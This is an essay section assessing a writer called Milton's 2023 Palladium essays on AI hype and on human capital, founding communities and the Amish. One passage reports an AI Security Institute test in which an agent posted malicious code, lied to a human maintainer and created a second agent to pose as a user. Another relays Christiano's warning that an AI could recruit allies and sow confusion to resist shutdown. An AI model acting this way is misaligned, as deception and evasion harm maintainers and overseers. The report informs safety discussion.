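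Palladium published differing views on AI. A week after Milton's essay, it published Tivy's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*. In *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Tivy argued that no AI could keep its values stable or rule the world as a single unified agent, but that AGI would cause human extinction if it worked. Perry's view in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) was closer to Milton's. Perry argued that people who ask how to make AI benevolent have already handed it decisions that belong to humans, and that they should build tools to widen human agency.

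People who expect an AI takeover would reply that they are no longer arguing from science fiction. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview the following week (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he estimated that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent.

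Christiano's reasons are that developers train a model by rewarding it for high scores, which is different from teaching it to want what people want, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied about the code and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

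Christiano's percentages are personal judgments, and one incident can't confirm them. But Milton's theory does not explain Christiano's warning well. It predicts that insiders will promote whatever brings in investment, and Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, hopes governments will slow the industry down.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The essay on Palladium's site carried no correction or update in July 2026. Milton had touched on the subject again in November 2023, writing in his essay on human capital that no post-human successor had appeared.

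Milton was most clearly wrong to treat rapid progress toward replacing human thought as mainly a story. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Live Science reported the solution and a mathematician's challenge over the credit in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The believers he criticized foresaw this better than he did, whatever their motives.

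The evidence on jobs is less clear. Milton wrote that employees "think their jobs are more at risk than they are". *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

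This is close to what the investment manager had predicted for junior analysts, and Milton's picture of people moving into more useful roles offers little to someone who never gets a first job. However, the report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began before AI agents could do much office work, when, as Milton noted, rising interest rates were already hurting tech companies.

Milton's claim that AI would be worth much less to the economy than the hype suggested has held up better so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already transforming most work, productivity should be growing faster. New technologies can take years to show up in such statistics, though,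 so the figure is better evidence about 2026 than about the long run. It doesn't support his stronger suggestion that AI might do net harm to the economy.

The hype has continued. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, spends three times as much on running AI as on its employees' salaries. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that the same ratio across the rest of the economy would suggest growth of close to 10 percent a year. He made the argument while announcing a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion.

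Milton also said that the human labor behind AI was "massive and growing", and Mercor is good evidence that it still is. Foody claims the company has more than five million experts in its network. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Mercor's more modest figure of about 30,000 professionals working on the platform each week. The work also pays more now. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering lawyers that rate.

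AI companies need these people because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is any good. The companies pay professionals to write detailed standards for good work and use those standards to train models. 凤凰网 describes Katya, a writer who lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT and then took a job at Mercor writing model answers and standards for judging them. No one told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and she soon learned it had been canceled. Her case fits what Milton wrote about hidden labor, but it is hard to use as evidence against AI replacing workers, since her job was to teach a model to do her old work.

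Google DeepMind's experience is better evidence that people are still needed in daily work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is the sort of reorganized labor that Milton had in mind, although about 12 percent of changes needed no human involvement.

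Milton predicted more than one AI bubble but gave no dates or sizes, so his prediction can hardly be proven wrong. It is also difficult to judge against cases like Scale AI, whose falling share price in 2023 looked like a bubble deflating. Paoli (2025) reports in *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* that the company's founder signed that deal with Meta two years later.

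His claim about institutions has to be judged on different evidence. Milton wrote that nothing deep learning had produced had "even a theoretical pathway" to changing the basic ways in which institutions work. Institutions would keep growing and decaying, and bureaucracies would keep trying to expand. Principal-agent conflicts, in which people who act on others' behalf serve themselves instead, would sometimes still occur. He takes the same view of politics in his essays on the state. A machine that proves theorems does not refute it, because a ministry with excellent AI could still be slow, self-serving and badly led.

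A takeover would refute it, since human institutions would no longer be in charge. But Christiano's scenario relies on some of the weaknesses that Milton expected to last. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the tech companies. The training problem that worries Christiano is a principal-agent conflict in which the agent is a machine. Milton could therefore be right that such conflicts are permanent and still have underestimated the danger, because he considered them only among people.

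## The 2023 essay on human capital and founding communities

Less than four months after his essay on AI, Milton returned to the question of whom institutions serve. Milton (2023) argues in *You Won't Survive As Human Capital* that modern states and companies treat people as inputs, and that readers who want their families to last should form close communities of their own. This view differs greatly from his earlier confidence that a strong state could renew a society.

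### People as inputs

Milton uses "human capital" to describe how states and firms treat the people they govern and employ. From childhood on, he writes, people spend much of their lives proving their value to large organizations, which measure their abilities and shape even what they love and fear. These organizations rarely answer to any particular person. He blames nobody alive for this, and he admits that no rival system has outcompeted it. Even the Taliban, he says, have accepted the advantages of a professional bureaucracy.

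Milton sees a weakness in this order because it needs people but does not sustain their numbers. Having children is inconvenient for anyone who must keep proving their usefulness, and many people will never have any. He calls the whole system "incompatible with life" because, he says, no attempt to raise birth rates has reversed the decline in advanced societies. He gives no national birth rates and does not consider other explanations for the decline.

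Milton thinks that neither institutions nor technology can replace people as the agents of history, so he rejects the hope that a government could use machines to make up for the missing people. He quotes H. G. Wells, who in 1945 despaired of humanity and expected some other animal to take its place. In Milton's view, Wells's heirs are the transhumanists, who want technology to transform human beings, and the accelerationists, who want to speed up technological change. He observes that none of them has produced humanity's successor, which fits his skepticism about AGI.

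The argument about birth rates depends heavily on this claim about machines. If machines could do most of the work and help run the institutions, families would still die out, but the system could carry on without them.

### How a people begins

Milton's alternative starts from "ethnogenesis", the birth of a new people. In his account, a small population adopts a shared way of making a living, marries within itself, has enough children to grow, and comes to see itself as distinct from its rivals. It then absorbs or displaces its neighbors, or rules them as a separate class. He thinks this often begins with several thousand families, of which perhaps a few hundred dominate.

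He supports this with figures from five settings. They are his own and remain unverified.

| Case | Milton's figure | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 200 to 300 | Patrician families | The city's early generations |
| Athens and Sparta | 20,000 to 40,000 | Male citizens | At their height |
| Norman England | About 8,000 | Landholders | After the Conquest |
| France | Never more than several thousand | Noble families | Up to the Revolution |
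| American colonies | Hundreds in each major center | Families | At the time of the Revolution |

Milton calls these numbers consistent. His explanation is that a few hundred to a few thousand families is the scale at which people can form real bonds and act together. He writes that groups of thousands would still drive events even if 100 billion people lived across the solar system.

The figures are not directly comparable, because one family could include several male citizens or landholders. The Greek figures come from the cities' peak, and Milton says only that the number must have been much smaller at the start. The French figure runs to the end of the old regime, when, as he says, few noble families had truly feudal roots. Together the cases show that ruling groups were small compared with the populations they ruled, but not that groups of a certain size are good at founding societies.

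As in his essay on charter cities, Milton picked cases he already knew had succeeded. Many clans, sects and colonies of similar size must have disappeared without founding anything, so readers can't tell whether joining one is a good bet.

His discussion of European expansion covers a wider range of groups, including pirate bands, religious orders, colonies and chartered companies. These groups grew in fits and starts, he writes, and later empires made up the story that their success was predestined. He still doesn't say how many failed. Chartered companies also got their charters from governments, so they are poor examples of people building something without state backing.

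### Why founders lose their institutions

In Milton's account, a state begins as its founders' tool and can carry their marks for centuries. The British parliament still uses Norman French phrases when the monarch approves a law. But institutions drift from their founders' purposes. The warlike culture of Rome's patricians won an empire and then contributed to civil wars. Julius Caesar and Augustus saved the state, but by the imperial period most of the original patrician lines had died out, and plebeians and foreigners had risen into Roman offices.

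Milton had discussed an American case with the writer Charles Coulombe in Palladium's *The Rise and Fall of the WASPs* (2022). They talked about how separate networks of white Anglo-Saxon Protestant families became a national elite within a few generations and then lost that position, and about how deliberately the WASPs had cultivated their own culture.

Milton concludes from such cases that people should not confuse their own interests with symbols such as "patriotism", "freedom" or "democracy", which make them feel part of a ruling group that does not include them. He wants them to attend to interests they can identify for themselves, including the survival of their lineage, their livelihood and their spiritual goals.

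Milton tells readers to form founding groups so that their lineages will gain power and fame over the coming centuries, but the patricians formed such a group, and most of their lineages died out. A new community would need some way to hold together after it succeeded, and Milton looks for one among the Amish.

### The Amish example

The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in North America, that limit their use of modern technology and have traditionally lived by farming. Milton says they grew from 5,000 people to 370,000 in a hundred years and acquired huge amounts of land, although they showed little explicit concern for power. These figures are also his own and unverified.

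Milton attributes the growth to how Amish religion and work support each other. Their faith commits them to family farms and communal manual labor. Land near a settlement soon becomes expensive, so they have to keep founding new settlements. Loyalty benefits people as long as they earn their living through their ties to the community. He expects them to loosen those ties once they can earn more by doing so, even if the gains are short-term.

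He sees this happening in Holmes County, home to nearly half of Ohio's Amish, where some now carry smartphones and wear Adidas sneakers. Between a fifth and a quarter of the state's Amish children attend mainstream public schools, and fertility is a quarter lower in families that do not farm. He thinks the Amish are founding far too few colonies, and that many of the new ones are too small. He suggests that if they want smartphones, they will need their own closed network with a strict firewall against the internet.

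The fertility figure compares families by occupation, so it can't show whether phones or schools made the difference. Families that gave up farming may have been less committed to begin with, or unable to afford land. Milton's population figures imply that each generation of 25 years was almost three times the size of the last, which means nearly six of each couple's children survived and stayed Amish. Even with a quarter fewer children, each generation would be more than twice as large as the one before. Children leaving the community would be a more serious threat, but Milton gives no figures for that.

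Milton concludes that a community's work should depend on its members' bonds, so that earning a living strengthens those bonds. He thinks industry needs similar qualities, such as loyalty, close coordination and a willingness to take risks together, and that companies often move production abroad to find workers who still have them. He does not want his readers to become Amish or flee to the countryside, but he names no trade or place for a new community. He says its way of life could not be completely planned in advance.

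### Earlier arguments about founders and elites

Milton had been looking for people who could renew society before he settled on families. In Palladium's *Building a Developmentalist Class* (2021), he and Tivy asked which classes want to invest in growth. They contrasted "accumulative" and "developmental" approaches to industry and argued that a country needs a "class of the state" with interests beyond individual finance.

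That July, he developed the idea in the Palladium essay *The Rebirth of Industrial Mastery* (2021). It opens with the example of the Moon landing. A generation of American leaders had learned from the Second World War how to build institutions quickly, and they already knew the people who could run them. Milton thought later elites had lost this ability and become suspicious of founders.

Milton's central term in the essay is "social sanction", the approval by which people in authority show others which lives are worth imitating. He argued that at Harvard and Yale it steers talented students into consulting and finance. A society that honors successful founders encourages more people to take risks. Founders also need to master a whole field, which takes long immersion. Henry Ford worked as an engineer at an Edison company before he transformed car manufacturing, and Taiichi Ohno spent his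 career with the Toyoda family's businesses, where he designed Toyota's production system. Milton suggested that ambitious people might have to leave America for a while to learn, since it had moved so much of its manufacturing abroad.

The essay also describes America as full of "dead plans", institutions that have outlasted their purposes. Western Union built a telegraph monopoly in the nineteenth century, gave up telegraphy and now survives on payment transfers and other services. The human capital essay makes a similar argument about whole states.

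Milton defined elites in 2021 as the people who decide how a society uses its surplus wealth, whether or not they own it. The definition includes landowners and industrialists, but also medieval clerics, Chinese party bosses and the most influential American journalists. That September, in Palladium's *The Cultivation of Elites* (2021), he and Tivy discussed why money does not confer elite status, why founding institutions requires privilege, and whether America now has only an upper-middle class. In December, introducing a print edition on elites, they argued that people need both institutional and personal investment to learn to act as an elite (Palladium, 2021). The edition included articles on the WASPs and on Skull and Bones, the Yale secret society. Milton had already written that replacing Yale would be easier than replacing Skull and Bones, because lasting personal bonds pass a way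 of life down the generations.

In 2021 Milton still hoped that people in power would recognize new founders and work with them. By November 2023 he told readers that the regimes they lived under did not represent their fundamental interests, though he does not explain what changed his mind.

Milton's July 2023 essay on charity, *The Triumph of the Good Samaritan*, may belong to the same line of thought. Palladium's summary of it includes the phrase "form of life", which Milton used four months later to mean the shared habits and work that make a people. If he meant the same thing in both essays, charity would include holding members of a community to its standards, much as he wants the Amish to do.

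### The case for impersonal rules

The economic historian John Wallis and his colleagues Douglass North and Barry Weingast give a partly similar account of how states begin, but they have a much higher opinion of impersonal institutions. They describe most large societies of the past 10,000 years as "natural states", in which powerful people grant each other privileges and avoid fighting because violence would put those privileges at risk.

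Wallis (2011), in *Institutions, organizations, impersonality, and interests*, contrasts this with rules that treat everyone the same. He distinguishes such rules from dealings between strangers. A merchant might trust a stranger because he knows that the man's kin or community will answer for him. That trust still depends on who the stranger is, which would make no difference under an impersonal rule.

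Wallis (2022) writes in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development* that a handful of societies began enforcing impersonal rules on a broad scale in the mid-nineteenth century. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) argue in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* that these societies became today's advanced capitalist democracies. Between 1820 and 2008, average income grew 22-fold in the richest countries, compared with 11-fold worldwide. Impersonal rules can't explain the whole gap, since the same countries were already among the richest in 1820.

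Milton credits groups of founding families with creating the American elite, so the country's institutional history bears directly on his argument. In the early republic, legislatures often passed special acts that gave privileges to particular people, organizations or places. In *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020) describe how a fiscal crisis in the early 1840s discredited this system. Starting with Indiana in 1851, states banned the most common kinds of special legislation and required laws to be general, though even these laws did not treat women, children or enslaved people as equals. In *States, Not Nation*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2021) nonetheless conclude that the institutional changes that mattered most for American development came in this period rather than at the founding.

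If this research is right, America grew rich partly by limiting the kind of personal alliance that Milton recommends. An alliance of families that put its own lineages first would have good reason to seek privileges from the state. Milton could reply that small groups also wrote the new state constitutions, and that wealth does not solve falling birth rates, a problem this research does not address.

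Milton and Wallis also mean different things by impersonal institutions. Milton objects to organizations that treat people as interchangeable, while Wallis defends laws that apply equally to everyone. A country can have such organizations without such laws. China has an enormous bureaucracy and is not an advanced democracy, yet Milton and Tivy noted in 2021 that its population was close to stagnating. So equal laws are probably not what keeps birth rates low, and people who share Milton's dislike of bureaucratic life need not give them up. The Amish have a particular interest in keeping these laws. Wallis counts religious tolerance among the things that depend on impersonal rules, and the Amish growth Milton admires took place in a country that has such rules.

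### Immigration, kinship and citizenship

Milton writes that modern states see their populations as "fully replaceable first by immigration, and then eventually by technology". He contrasts France and Hungary, which still appeal to the idea of a real national community, with Britain and the United States, where citizenship is mainly about individual rights. He thinks both ideas of the nation are ideological, because tens of millions of people cannot act together as a small founding group can. He also thinks that formal rights do not create a community that could put them into practice.

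Milton's definition of a people includes kinship and marriage within the group. He also says that readers share interests with their "kin and collaborators", which could include people who are not relatives. He proposes no immigration policy and names no existing ethnic group that readers should join. He also doesn't say how an outsider could join one of the new communities, or whether members would have to marry each other.

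Liberals object that citizenship does not rest on descent. A naturalized immigrant can use the same courts and has the same vote as someone whose ancestors arrived centuries ago, and this equal standing makes them fellow citizens. Wallis does not discuss descent, but he argues that impersonal relationships require an identity, such as "citizen" or "resident", that applies equally to many people.

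He gives an example of what such an identity can achieve. After the disputed American presidential election of 2000, Al Gore and the Democrats accepted a Supreme Court ruling that lost them the presidency. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, hundreds of people died in two months of violence, which ended only when the rival factions agreed to create the post of prime minister for the losing candidate. Two elections are weak evidence, but the American case is hard to reconcile with Milton's view that a common political life is a fantasy in a large modern society, because millions of strangers followed a shared rule even when it hurt their own side.

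Rome is also a less discouraging example than Milton makes it. He acknowledges that the Roman state was at its height in the imperial era, after plebeians and foreigners had risen into its institutions. Their rise gave them a state, though Milton treats it as the story of a founding people losing its own.
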